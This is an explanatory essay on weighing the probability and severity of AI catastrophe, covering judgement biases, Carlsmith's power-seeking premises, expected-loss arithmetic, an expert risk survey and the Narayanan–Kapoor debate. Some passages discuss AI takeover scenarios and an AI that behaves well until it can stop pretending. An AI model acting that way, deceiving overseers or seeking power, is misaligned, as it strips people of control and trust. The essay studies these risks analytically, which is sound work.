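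When people separately judge the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes, the total can exceed 100%. Redelmeier and colleagues had four groups of physicians each judge one possible outcome for a heart attack patient, from dying in hospital to surviving for more than ten years. The patient had to have exactly one of the four outcomes, but the average probabilities added up to 164%. Medical students' estimates for two possibilities, surviving or dying in hospital, added up to 99%. The excess tends to grow with the number of parts, according to *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, a paper on a mathematical model of such judgements. So an analyst who estimates ten routes to AI catastrophe one at a time and adds them up may well get too high a total, even if none of the routes overlap.

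The total can also rise when evidence favours every possibility at once. Koehler and colleagues told people one course a student had taken and asked how likely the student was to be majoring in each of four social sciences. The four probabilities should have added up to 100% whatever the course, but the total was higher for a statistics course, which suits all four subjects, than for a physics course, which suits none of them especially well. News of a powerful AI model could have a similar effect on someone judging how likely takeover, misuse and accidents each are to be the cause if a catastrophe happens. The news makes all three easier to imagine, so the person may raise the probability of each, even though the probabilities cannot all go up.

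People also fail to notice what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed people a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, for a car that would not start. Some saw a version with several major branches removed. The missing causes then belonged under "all other problems", but people raised the probability of that category by much less than they should have. Experienced mechanics made the same mistake. People are therefore likely to assign too little probability to Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, which covers scenarios nobody has thought of yet.

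Listing more ways an event could happen doesn't always make people judge it more likely. *Unpacking Unpacking* (Redden and Frederick, 2011) found in six studies that listing the cases can make an event seem less likely, especially when people already have those cases in mind. The added detail makes the event harder to take in, and people treat that difficulty as a sign that it is improbable. In an experiment in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, people also judged an outcome less likely when they saw its probability split into several figures than when they saw one total. Those who mentioned the total when explaining their answers did not make this error. *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment* (Carlson and Yates, 1989) found that people very often judge "A or B" less likely than one of the two alone, as if they were averaging. Adding an unlikely route to a list could therefore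 make the whole list less convincing, even though another route cannot make the event less probable.

The effect in the gastroenteritis example is probably the most important of these for comparing A with the remainder. If an analyst compares a detailed takeover scenario (A) with "all other routes", A will tend to look like a large part of B. If another analyst lists takeover among ten equally detailed routes, it will tend to look like a small part. The two analysts could rank A and the remainder differently while agreeing on every fact. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that doctors compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, and the advice applies equally to AI.

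### Chains of premises and lists of causes

Writers on AI risk use both conjunctive and disjunctive models. Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI uses a conjunctive model, in which the catastrophe requires every step. It multiplies the probabilities of six premises, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Nate Soares, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a disjunctive model, in which any one of many failures could be enough to cause ruin. He argues that things go well only if researchers solve the technical problem, the organization that builds the system uses it well, and the rest of the world doesn't spoil the result.

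The two models can describe the same future, but people judge it differently depending on which one they use. Tversky and Kahneman warn that thinking in scenarios leads people to overestimate the chance that a plan made of likely steps will succeed, and to underestimate the chance that it will fail in one of many unlikely ways. This supports Soares against anyone who finds a plan for safe AI reassuring because each part of it looks likely to work. A plan with seven steps, each with a 90% chance of working if the earlier ones have worked, succeeds only 48% of the time.

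The weakness of the disjunctive argument is that the causes may overlap. Suppose three failures each have a probability of 30% and any one of them would cause ruin. The probability of ruin is 66% if the failures are independent, but only 30% if they always happen together. Readers who see the failures described one after another may estimate a probability closer to the sum, 90%, and research on support theory suggests that a longer list would increase the overestimate.

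Multiplying probabilities along a chain of premises can also mislead, an error that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the same institute, named the multiple-stage fallacy. Somebody who wants to make a claim look improbable can split it into many stages, give each a moderate probability and multiply. Yudkowsky thinks the answer usually comes out too low for three reasons. When people estimate a later stage, they don't fully take into account that the earlier stages would already have happened. They are reluctant to give any stage a probability close to 100%. They also forget that the outcome could happen without some of the stages.

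In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination, and noted that a 50% chance at each would give him about a 2% chance overall. A candidate who had survived four stages would have shown unusual strength, so 50% was probably too low for the fifth. Trump's win doesn't by itself show that the overall estimate was unreasonable, since events with a 2% probability do happen.

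Carlsmith's fifth premise, that AI systems that have already sought power and done enormous damage will go on to disempower humanity, is open to a similar challenge. Taking the earlier premises seriously can move an estimate of its probability in either direction. If that much has gone wrong, the people in charge may not be very competent, so the probability should perhaps be higher than it would seem today. But damage on that scale would also alarm governments and might finally make them act, which would lower the probability.

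Carlsmith replies that refusing to break a claim into premises can hide how much it assumes. A person who gives Carlsmith's scenario 20% without breaking it down is still committed to probabilities for the six premises that multiply to 20%, or about 76% each if they are all equal. Some people would hesitate to defend six such figures, and some evidence suggests they should. In earlier studies that Tversky and Kahneman cite, people's direct estimates of the probability of a combination of events were generally higher than the product of their estimates for the parts.

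Such a gap could mean that the direct estimate is too high or that the estimates for the parts are too low. Carlsmith's position still seems stronger, because an analyst can check a chain of premises for each of Yudkowsky's three mistakes, whereas a critic can't examine the reasoning behind a single unexplained figure. Forgetting other routes also does less harm if everyone treats the product as the probability of that one scenario, but it becomes a serious error when somebody presents it as the probability of AI catastrophe in general.

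### Six errors of ten points

Even an analyst who avoids all three mistakes can't estimate premises like these very precisely. The table gives Carlsmith's original estimates and shows how the product changes if each is ten percentage points lower or higher.

| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build AI that is highly capable, plans and understands power | 65% | 55% | 75% |
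| There are strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| It is much harder to build versions that don't seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do great damage | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| This grows until humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% (the maximum) |
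| **All six** | **5%** | **1.6%** | **13%** |

Few people could say with confidence whether one of these premises has a probability of 40% or 50%, yet the highest product is almost eight times the lowest. Errors in different directions largely cancel out. If the first estimate is ten points too low, the second ten points too high, and so on, the corrected product is 6%. The danger is a habit that pushes every estimate the same way, such as a reluctance to give estimates near 100%.

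Errors of this size can reverse the ranking of A and the remainder. In the running example, B has a probability of 20%, of which A accounts for 5% and the remainder for 15%. If A's 5% came from a chain like this one and the estimate for each step was ten points too low, A's correct probability would be 13% and the remainder's would be 7%.

### Correcting the estimate

Suppose an analyst gives a 5% probability to a serious AI catastrophe of any kind, then reads a takeover scenario and gives it 10%. One of the figures has to change, and the experiments don't determine which. The story may have made takeover seem more likely than it is. Or the earlier question may have had so little detail that the analyst didn't think of takeover and gave too low a figure. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both errors.

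The analyst could describe the main routes to catastrophe in similar detail, then imagine 100 futures and count how many follow each route, leaving a generous number for unknown routes. If this gives 5% for takeover and 20% for catastrophe, the analyst has good reason to replace the old estimates. The possibilities a description mentions could affect decisions as well as beliefs. In another of Redelmeier and colleagues' experiments, medical students read about a patient with a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned several possible diagnoses, 32% recommended a brain scan, compared with 20% when it mentioned only sinusitis. Some people's priorities may likewise depend on which AI scenarios they happen to have read.

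Lowering the estimated probability of takeover from 10% to 5% halves the expected benefit of work against it, if nothing else changes. If a year of that work had looked three times as valuable as a year spent on the other routes, it would still look one and a half times as valuable, so the analyst should switch only if its original advantage was less than twofold. The psychology of judgement can justify halving the probability, but the analyst needs other evidence to estimate how valuable each kind of work was before that correction.

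## Probability weighed against severity

Even a correct estimate of how probable a threat scenario is leaves out how much would be lost if it happened. People insure against house fires and not burnt dinners, though burnt dinners are far more probable, because a fire would destroy much more.

### Expected loss

Risk analysts usually combine probability and severity into an expected loss. They divide the possible futures into non-overlapping cases, multiply each case's probability by its severity, and add up the results. In the running example, suppose the remainder has a severity of 10 and A has a severity of 100, where the unit could be a million deaths. Like the probabilities, these figures are invented.

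| | Probability | Severity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder (B without A) | 15% | 10 | 1.5 |
| A | 5% | 100 | 5 |
| All of B | 20% | 32.5 on average | 6.5 |

The remainder is three times as probable as A, but A accounts for more than three-quarters of the expected loss. If a year of work removes a tenth of whichever threat it targets, it lowers the expected loss by 0.15 when directed at the remainder and by 0.5 when directed at A. A is therefore the better target here, whereas the remainder was better when the two were equally severe.

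Out of 100 imaginary futures, 80 have no catastrophe, 15 lose 10 units each and 5 lose 100 units each. The total loss is 650 units, an average of 6.5 per future, although no single future loses exactly 6.5.

The cases must not overlap, because an analyst who added A's 5 to B's 6.5 would count every case of A twice. B's expected loss can never be lower than A's, since extra cases can only add to the total. But most of B's 6.5 comes from A, so B's higher expected loss does not justify leaving A alone to work on the other routes, which account for only 1.5.

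A has the larger expected loss when

severity of A / severity of the remainder > P(remainder) / P(A)

In the example, the ratio on the right is 15/5, or 3, so A matters more if it is more than three times as severe as the remainder. With B fixed at 20%, the break-even point rises quickly as A becomes less probable:

| P(A) | P(remainder) | How many times as severe A must be to break even |
|---|---|---|
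| 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 5% | 15% | 3 |
| 2% | 18% | 9 |
| 1% | 19% | 19 |
| 0.1% | 19.9% | 199 |

The severity in these calculations is an average over all the cases of a scenario, and it can be very different from the severity of a typical case. Suppose nine-tenths of the cases of A cause a loss of 10 units and the other tenth cause a loss of 910. The average is still 100. An analyst who imagines a typical takeover attempt, one that does a lot of damage before people stop it, will give A a severity of 10 and an expected loss of 0.5, and will wrongly rank it below the remainder.

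### The probability of losing at least a given amount

Severity usually comes in many degrees. Analysts can show them all on an exceedance curve, like Kaplan and Garrick's, which gives the probability of losing at least a given amount. In the running example, the probability of losing at least 10 units is 20%, because both A and the remainder would do that much damage. The probability of losing at least 11 units is only 5%. It stays there up to a loss of 100, then drops to zero.

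The probability of losses at or above a threshold never rises as the threshold increases, so someone who ranks "at least 10" against "at least 100" by probability will always put the milder threshold first or tie the two, whatever the facts about AI are.

The area under the curve is the expected loss. The first 10 units have a 20% chance of being lost and contribute 2. The next 90 have a 5% chance and contribute 4.5, which gives the same total of 6.5 as before. Over two-thirds of the expected loss comes from the 90 units that are less likely to be lost.

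Some institutions use the curve differently. They choose a loss they could not survive and limit its probability. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. *The risk of climate ruin* (Bettis, Dietz and Silver, 2016) suggests that governments treat greenhouse gas emissions similarly, by deciding how large a risk of the very worst outcome they will accept. A government might then tolerate a 15% chance of a loss it could recover from and still find a 5% chance of A far too high. It would need to know only that A is beyond recovery, not exactly how many times worse A is.

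### Attention to extreme warming

Climate research offers a test of whether scientists pay most attention to the probable outcomes or to the severe ones. Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Betting on the best case*, searched reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) for mentions of temperatures such as "3 °C". They then compared the share of mentions that each temperature received with the probability of that much warming, using estimates by the economists Gernot Wagner and Martin Weitzman. These are the results for a greenhouse gas concentration of 700 parts per million, which many scenarios without strong new climate policies pass by 2100:

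| Warming | Probability at 700 parts per million | Share of temperature mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C or more | about two-thirds | just over 10% |
| 6 °C or more | 10% | under 1% |

Over half of the mentions were of 1.5 °C. Warming of at least 1.5 °C is almost certain at that concentration, but warming of about 1.5 °C is improbable, and the most probable single value, 3 °C, received less than 3% of mentions. So probability doesn't explain the pattern, and neither does severity, since damage probably grows faster than temperature. Jehn and colleagues think the most obvious explanation is political. Governments adopted a 2 °C target in 2010 and added a 1.5 °C aim in the 2015 Paris Agreement, and the IPCC wrote a special report on 1.5 °C at their request.

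The two rows of the table overlap, because warming of 6 °C is also warming of at least 3 °C. Comparing expected losses requires two separate ranges, 3 to 6 °C, with a probability of about 57%, and 6 °C or more, with a probability of 10%. The higher range accounts for most of the expected loss if it does about six times as much damage as the lower one.

Counting mentions is a rough way to measure attention. The researchers found that, for each temperature from 5 to 10 °C, at most 57% of mentions referred to a change in the global average. One IPCC report mentioned 8 °C three times, but one mention was about local warming in the Arctic and another was about the temperature at which salmon do best. The gap between mentions and probabilities also depends on the concentration. They roughly match at 450 parts per million, or at 550 if the special report on 1.5 °C is excluded.

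Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Climate Endgame*, argue that researchers have neglected the worst outcomes, including the collapse of societies and human extinction. They propose a research programme on questions such as how warming could cause mass deaths and trigger wars or financial crises. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, reply that scientists and the public already give catastrophic scenarios a great deal of attention. They agree that IPCC reports emphasize warming below 2 °C, but think the reports also overemphasize catastrophe. Their example is RCP8.5, a very high emissions pathway that leads to a little over 4 °C of warming by the end of the century.

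The original team defended its position in *Reply to Burgess et al* (2022), describing catastrophic climate risks in the subtitle as "neglected, plausible, and safe to study". Both sides may be right about the literature, because a paper on how RCP8.5 would affect wheat harvests is research on extreme warming but needn't address whether hungry countries would go to war. Both sides also agree that severity matters. Burgess and colleagues want society to make avoiding catastrophe a priority even if it is unlikely, but they object to overstating its likelihood.

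### A survey of 272 AI experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked experts to judge the probability and severity of harm from 24 AI risks. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each had at least two years of relevant work experience or three substantial research contributions. They rated only the risks they considered themselves expert in, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

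For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organizations and governments make cost-effective efforts. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including damage to infrastructure, democracy and privacy. The levels for physical and financial harm were:

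| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | at most minor injuries | under $10,000 |
| 2. Minor | moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| 4. Severe | mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| 5. Catastrophic | more than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

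MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study, told experts to use the highest level when a risk could do several kinds of harm. A wave of fraud that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would therefore be rated catastrophic, and so would human extinction. Treating $100 billion as equal to a million deaths values each life at $100,000, far less than governments do when they assess safety rules. The researchers acknowledge that the thresholds for different harms may not be equivalent. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

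Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% probability of catastrophe by 2030. Those 18 probabilities add up to at least 180%, so they can't describe separate cases. A biological weapon designed with the help of AI, for example, fits both "weapons and cyberattacks" and "dangerous capabilities". Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures do not show how likely it is that at least one catastrophe will happen. For the same reason, nobody can multiply the 24 probabilities by severities and add them up to get a total expected loss. (Whether anyone can estimate such probabilities well is also in dispute, and forecasters with good track records tend to give lower figures than experts in the field.)

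The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity, plus misalignment (AI that acts against human goals or values). Of the 24 risks, misalignment is the closest to A, though it also includes much less serious failures.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Probability of catastrophe, business as usual | Probability of catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations | Experts naming it among their top three concerns |
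|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 21.6% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | outside the top five |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 26.8% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 23.5% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% | outside the top five |
| Misalignment | outside the top five | about 17% | 9% | outside the top five |

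"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI that could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" covers races between companies or countries that lead them to release unsafe systems. The differences between the top risks are small. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the probability of a catastrophe is 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 12.1% to 24.8% for power centralization.

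False information is among the five most severe risks and misalignment isn't, even though the experts thought misalignment more likely to cause a catastrophe. This is because of how the researchers calculated average severity. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains that they averaged the numbers assigned to the severity levels, weighted by probability. A catastrophic outcome counts as 5 and a substantial one as 3, so a catastrophic outcome counts only five-thirds as much as a substantial one, even though it involves at least 10,000 times as many deaths.

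Suppose one risk is certain to do substantial harm, and another has a 60% chance of negligible harm and a 40% chance of catastrophe. The first has a higher average severity, 3.0 compared with 2.6, but it will kill fewer than 100 people, while the second has an expected death toll of over 400,000. Because average severity on this scale doesn't measure expected loss, it makes probable, moderate harms look too important compared with improbable, extreme ones.

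Ranking by the probability of catastrophe avoids this problem, but it treats a disaster with a million deaths and the extinction of humanity as equally bad. A risk that mostly threatens to kill a million people could have a higher probability of catastrophe than one that mostly threatens to kill everyone, and still have a much lower expected loss.

The question about top concerns produced a third ranking. Each expert could choose up to three of the 24 risks, including ones outside their own field. Weapons and cyberattacks came first and power centralization second, followed by disinformation and influence (22.1%), then loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6% each). "Loss of consensus reality" means that personalized misinformation leaves people without a shared picture of the facts. Overreliance on AI was eighth among the concerns but only twentieth by average severity.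 The researchers suggest that some risks may come to mind more easily, or that experts care about things the severity scale doesn't measure. The two questions also had different respondents, since only specialists rated each risk's severity.

### The effect of mitigation in the survey

Pragmatic mitigations lowered the average severity of every risk by 0.36 to 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The probability of catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics, 9 for weapons and cyberattacks, and 8 for misalignment. All 24 risks still had at least a 5% probability of catastrophe, and five remained above 10%: the three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). Saeri and colleagues point out that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, much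 as insurers use an exceedance curve.

The size of each fall depends partly on how high the risk started, so it does not measure tractability, the share of a threat that a given amount of extra effort removes. If mitigations halved every risk, a probability of 20% would fall by 10 points and one of 10% by only 5, although both risks would be equally tractable. The risks rank differently when the reductions are calculated as shares. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics fall by about the same number of points, but dangerous capabilities lose a little under half their probability and competitive dynamics well over half.

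Even the shares do not measure tractability, because the survey did not specify an amount of effort. The researchers described pragmatic mitigations only briefly, so one expert may have imagined a few safety tests and another an international treaty. Some of the measures may already be under way, so part of the reduction may need no extra effort. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the same team, presents several experts' comments as views on the "tractability" of the most severe harms. But the paper itself lists the feasibility of reducing each risk among the things the survey did not ask about, and describes its ranking as one of perceived danger.

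### Where probability is the better guide

In software security, probability deserves more weight than many organizations have given it. Researchers discover tens of thousands of software flaws every year, far more than most organizations can fix promptly. Organizations commonly fix the severe ones first, using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates each flaw from 0 to 10. The newer Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

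FIRST, the international association of security teams that runs both systems, compared the two policies using 139,473 known flaws and the attacks of October 2023. Attackers exploited 3,852 of them, just under 3% of the flaws, that month.

| Policy | Flaws to fix | Exploited flaws among them | Share of all exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything with a severity of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 82% |
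| Fix everything with at least a 10% chance of exploitation | 3,735 | 2,435 | 63% |

An organization that prioritized flaws by severity would have fixed about 25 for each one that attackers exploited, compared with about 1.5 for an organization that prioritized them by probability. The probability policy left 1,417 exploited flaws unfixed, roughly twice as many as the severity policy, but it took less than a twentieth of the work. A team with time for only 4,000 repairs could not have followed the severity policy.

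The comparison undervalues severity scores a little, because it counts each exploited flaw once, however much damage the attack did. Severity scores aren't meant to predict which flaws attackers will use, and EPSS doesn't estimate what an attack would cost a particular organization. A flaw with a 90% chance of exploitation and a cost of $10,000 has an expected loss of $9,000. A flaw with a 0.1% chance and a cost of $50 million has an expected loss of $50,000, and a hospital or power company would be right to fix that one first.

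Probability is so useful here because it ranges from well under 0.1% to over 90% across flaws, while more than half of them have a severity score of 7 or higher. When one flaw is a thousand times as likely to be exploited as another, the second has to do over a thousand times as much damage to matter more. In the running example, the remainder is only three times as probable as A, which a difference in severity can outweigh much more easily. Security teams also find out every month whether the predictions were right, whereas nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to check estimates against.

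### Ranking risks on a grid

Many organizations want to consider both factors without calculating expected losses, so they use a risk matrix, a grid with rows for probability and columns for severity. The colour of each cell shows its priority, such as green for low, yellow for medium and red for high. The risk analyst Tony Cox showed that such grids can rank risks in the wrong order. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains his argument.

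A risk grid gives every risk in a cell the same rating, and it can put a smaller risk in a higher category than a larger one. Suppose probability and impact both run from 0 to 1, and a two-by-two grid divides each at 0.5. A risk is "low" if both numbers are below 0.5, "high" if both are above it, and "medium" otherwise. A risk with a probability of 0.6 and an impact of 0.15 is medium, with an expected loss of 0.09. A risk with a probability of 0.35 and an impact of 0.4 is low, but its expected loss is 0.14.

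Such mistakes are most common when the more probable risks tend to be milder. In both of these examples, probability and impact add up to 0.75. If they do so for every risk on a list, none is rated high, and every risk rated medium has a smaller expected loss than every risk rated low. Using the grid would then be worse than choosing at random, which is why Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. Lists of AI threats may well follow this pattern, since minor failures are common and extinction could happen at most once.

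Cox then set three conditions for a grid to avoid the worst errors. Every red risk must be larger than every green one, a small increase in probability and impact must never turn a green risk red without passing through yellow, and cells containing equal risks must have the same colour as far as possible. For a grid with three rows, three columns and three colours, only one colouring meets all three conditions. The bottom row and left column are green, the top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

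On an evenly divided grid of this kind, every risk with a probability below a third is in the bottom row and therefore green, however severe it is. A and the remainder, at 5% and 15%, would both be green, and so would a 30% chance of extinction. An organization can give improbable risks more room by dividing the probability axis at, say, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. But risks with the same expected loss lie along a diagonal from probable and mild to improbable and severe, and no arrangement of rectangular cells can follow a diagonal exactly. Anyone who has the numbers needed to place a risk accurately on the grid can simply multiply them. (Cox also showed that scoring risks separately goes wrong when one measure reduces several of them together.)

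### Very small probabilities of very large losses

Multiplying probability by severity produces strange results when the probability is tiny and the possible loss has no limit. In 2007, Yudkowsky described a stranger who asks for five dollars and threatens to use magical powers to kill a vast number of people if he doesn't get it. The threat is almost certainly empty. But if the victim gives it any probability above zero, the stranger can name a number of deaths so large that the expected loss from refusing is greater than five dollars. Yudkowsky called this "Pascal's mugging", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite happiness is a good reason to believe in God.

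The best argument for following expected value even here proceeds in small steps. In a version by the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, the first choice is between saving some number of lives for certain and having a 99% chance of saving ten times as many. Most people would accept a slightly lower chance for such a large gain. They could then accept a chance that is 1% lower again, in relative terms, of saving ten times as many as that, and so on. After 2,000 steps, the chance of saving anybody is about two in a billion. Someone who accepts every step and ranks options consistently has to prefer that tiny chance of an enormous benefit to the original certainty. Avoiding this conclusion means refusing one of the steps, and it is hard to find one at which a 1% lower chance outweighs ten times as many lives.

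Other philosophers prefer to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. In the eighteenth century, the Comte de Buffon proposed a threshold of one in 10,000. He estimated that a 56-year-old man has this chance of dying within the next day, and such men ordinarily disregard it. Bradley Monton has more recently suggested a threshold of about one in two quadrillion. A threshold protects people from the mugger. Another reason to adopt one is that nobody has evidence that could distinguish a probability of one in a quadrillion from one a thousand times smaller, though the expected loss would differ by a factor of a thousand.

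Any threshold is arbitrary, however, and its effect depends on how finely an analyst divides the possibilities. If somebody splits A into 1,000 equally likely routes to takeover, each has a probability of 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Buffon's threshold would then allow them to ignore every route, and with them the whole 5%. Defenders of thresholds can count similar routes as one scenario, but then they have to decide how broad a scenario to use, and a broad enough one will bring back the possibilities that the threshold was supposed to exclude. An upper limit on how bad any loss can count as being would also stop the mugger, but beyond that limit, a disaster that kills twice as many people would count as no worse.

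Nobody has to settle this debate to assess a 5% scenario, because one in 20 is 500 times Buffon's threshold. People routinely insure against less likely events. In the example, A's expected loss is larger because A is ten times as severe as the remainder and a third as probable, and neither ratio is extreme. Even much lower estimates would not obviously make A negligible. Saeri and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments that gave probabilities of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030, defined more strictly, for example as 800 million deaths. Only the lowest of those figures is as low as Buffon's threshold.

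A critic could object that the relevant probability is the chance that one person's work prevents the catastrophe, which is much smaller than 5%. If 1,000 researchers together reduced the probability of A from 5% to 4%, the average contribution would be one in 100,000, and under Buffon's rule each could decide not to do the work. But a funder deciding whether to pay all 1,000 is choosing between a 5% and a 4% chance of catastrophe. That one-point difference is an ordinary probability, and it would be odd to ignore it because the work is divided among 1,000 people.

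## Priorities when the probabilities are disputed

An expected loss is only as reliable as the probability used to calculate it, and estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ enormously. The monotonicity rule holds regardless of which estimates are used, which is part of its appeal, but it doesn't establish how much more probable B is than A, and priorities may depend on that.

The three analysts in this table are invented, and all follow the rule. As before, a case of A causes a loss of 100 units and a case of the remainder causes a loss of 10.

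| Analyst | P(A) | P(remainder) | P(B) | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from the remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 4.9% | 5% | 0.1 | 0.49 |
| Moderate | 5% | 15% | 20% | 5 | 1.5 |
| Worried | 30% | 10% | 40% | 30 | 1 |

If a year of work removes the same share of either threat, the sceptical analyst should work on the remainder and the other two should work on A. The sceptical and moderate analysts should choose differently even though both think the remainder is more probable than A.

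### Can a risk be too speculative?

One response to such disagreement is to treat threats differently when nobody can estimate their probability well. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take this approach in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published. They expect AI to transform society as electricity did, over decades and with people remaining in control, and they call this the median outcome. (A median forecast is compatible with a substantial risk. In the running example, 80 of 100 futures have no catastrophe, so the median future has none either.)

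Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true risk may be zero and research could reveal whether it is. The asteroid YR4 was a speculative risk by this definition. In early 2025, astronomers gave it a probability of about 2% of hitting the Earth in 2032, but it was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war involves a different kind of uncertainty and is not speculative in this sense. When an analyst gives it a 10% probability over the next decade, the uncertainty is mostly about how events will unfold, and more observation is unlikely to remove it.

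Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss. In one thought experiment, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips takes over the world's resources to do so. They doubt that anyone would give such a system that much power. A robot that broke traffic laws because someone told it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would fail its early tests, and its developers would shut it down and redesign it. A system might instead behave well until it had enough power to stop pretending, but they regard deception as an engineering problem that developers can detect and correct, partly with the help of AI.

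They also reject using probability estimates to set policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules, but AI catastrophes have neither a record nor a precise model. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude, and it may be unclear whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. For example, limiting access to powerful AI could help contain a superintelligence, but it could also concentrate power in a few companies and create single points of failure.

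Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. They emphasize resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage from unexpected events. Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government would be useful however AI develops. They also want governments to fund research that reduces the uncertainty.

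The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. Eli Lifland, one of its writers, accepts that adding detail makes a scenario less likely to be true, but says in the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026) that specific hypotheses are still worth working out, even if each is unlikely. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the group reads their essay as suggesting that governments shouldn't focus on speculative risks, though it acknowledges that they never explicitly recommend this.

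Its first objection is that the category makes no sense. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16% to 40%. Two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold over the yearly risk of dying in a nuclear war. Somebody who knew the future would give either nuclear war or AI catastrophe a probability of 0% or 100%. The answer to either question could depend on an unknown fact, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan or whether future AI systems will behave like agents. The group grants that AI is the harder case, but only in degree. It also points out that Narayanan and Kapoor take AI's erosion of social trust seriously without having a precise model of it.

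The second objection is that setting speculative risks aside would be a mistake even if the category made sense. In early March 2020, some people extrapolated the growth of COVID-19 in Wuhan and expected a pandemic. Others replied that this forecast relied on unproven assumptions, such as that the virus would spread as easily in other countries. The AI Futures Project thinks governments should have acted on the best guess available, because certainty might have come too late. It admits that some scares come to nothing, like the one about Halley's Comet in 1910, but it objects to treating great uncertainty about a threat as certainty that the threat is harmless.

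The group argues against waiting even if transformative AI is 25 or 100 years away, noting that people now wish earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and prescribed fewer antibiotics. The group concedes that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, so early work on them should be discounted somewhat, but not without limit.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that research can resolve some uncertainties much faster than others, but that doesn't change the probability someone should use today. Suppose the assumptions behind A have a 10% chance of being true, and A has a 50% chance of happening if they are. A then has a probability of 5%, and someone who must act now should give it the same weight as any other 5% risk of equal severity. Someone who can wait could instead see whether research changes the 5% to 0% or 50%. Astronomers could wait because they had seven years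 to take more measurements of YR4, whereas governments facing COVID-19 had only weeks.

The two sides therefore disagree more about how much to do before research on speculative risks produces results than about whether to do that research. Agreeing on policies that are useful in every future doesn't settle this, because other policies help in one future and do harm in another. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously promoting competition and the open release of AI models, while acknowledging that this might make a superintelligence harder to control. That choice makes sense if a superintelligence is sufficiently unlikely or if, as they also argue, limits on access would fail anyway. The first reason is a judgement of probability, even though they don't put a number on it.

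### Evidence since the exchange

The AI Futures Project's forecast depends on AI speeding up AI research, and researchers have begun to measure this. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a November 2026 report on the AI company Anthropic by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two, and attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. It described the 80% figure as substantially uncertain. Anthropic, which had commissioned the report, redacted the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders can't check it.

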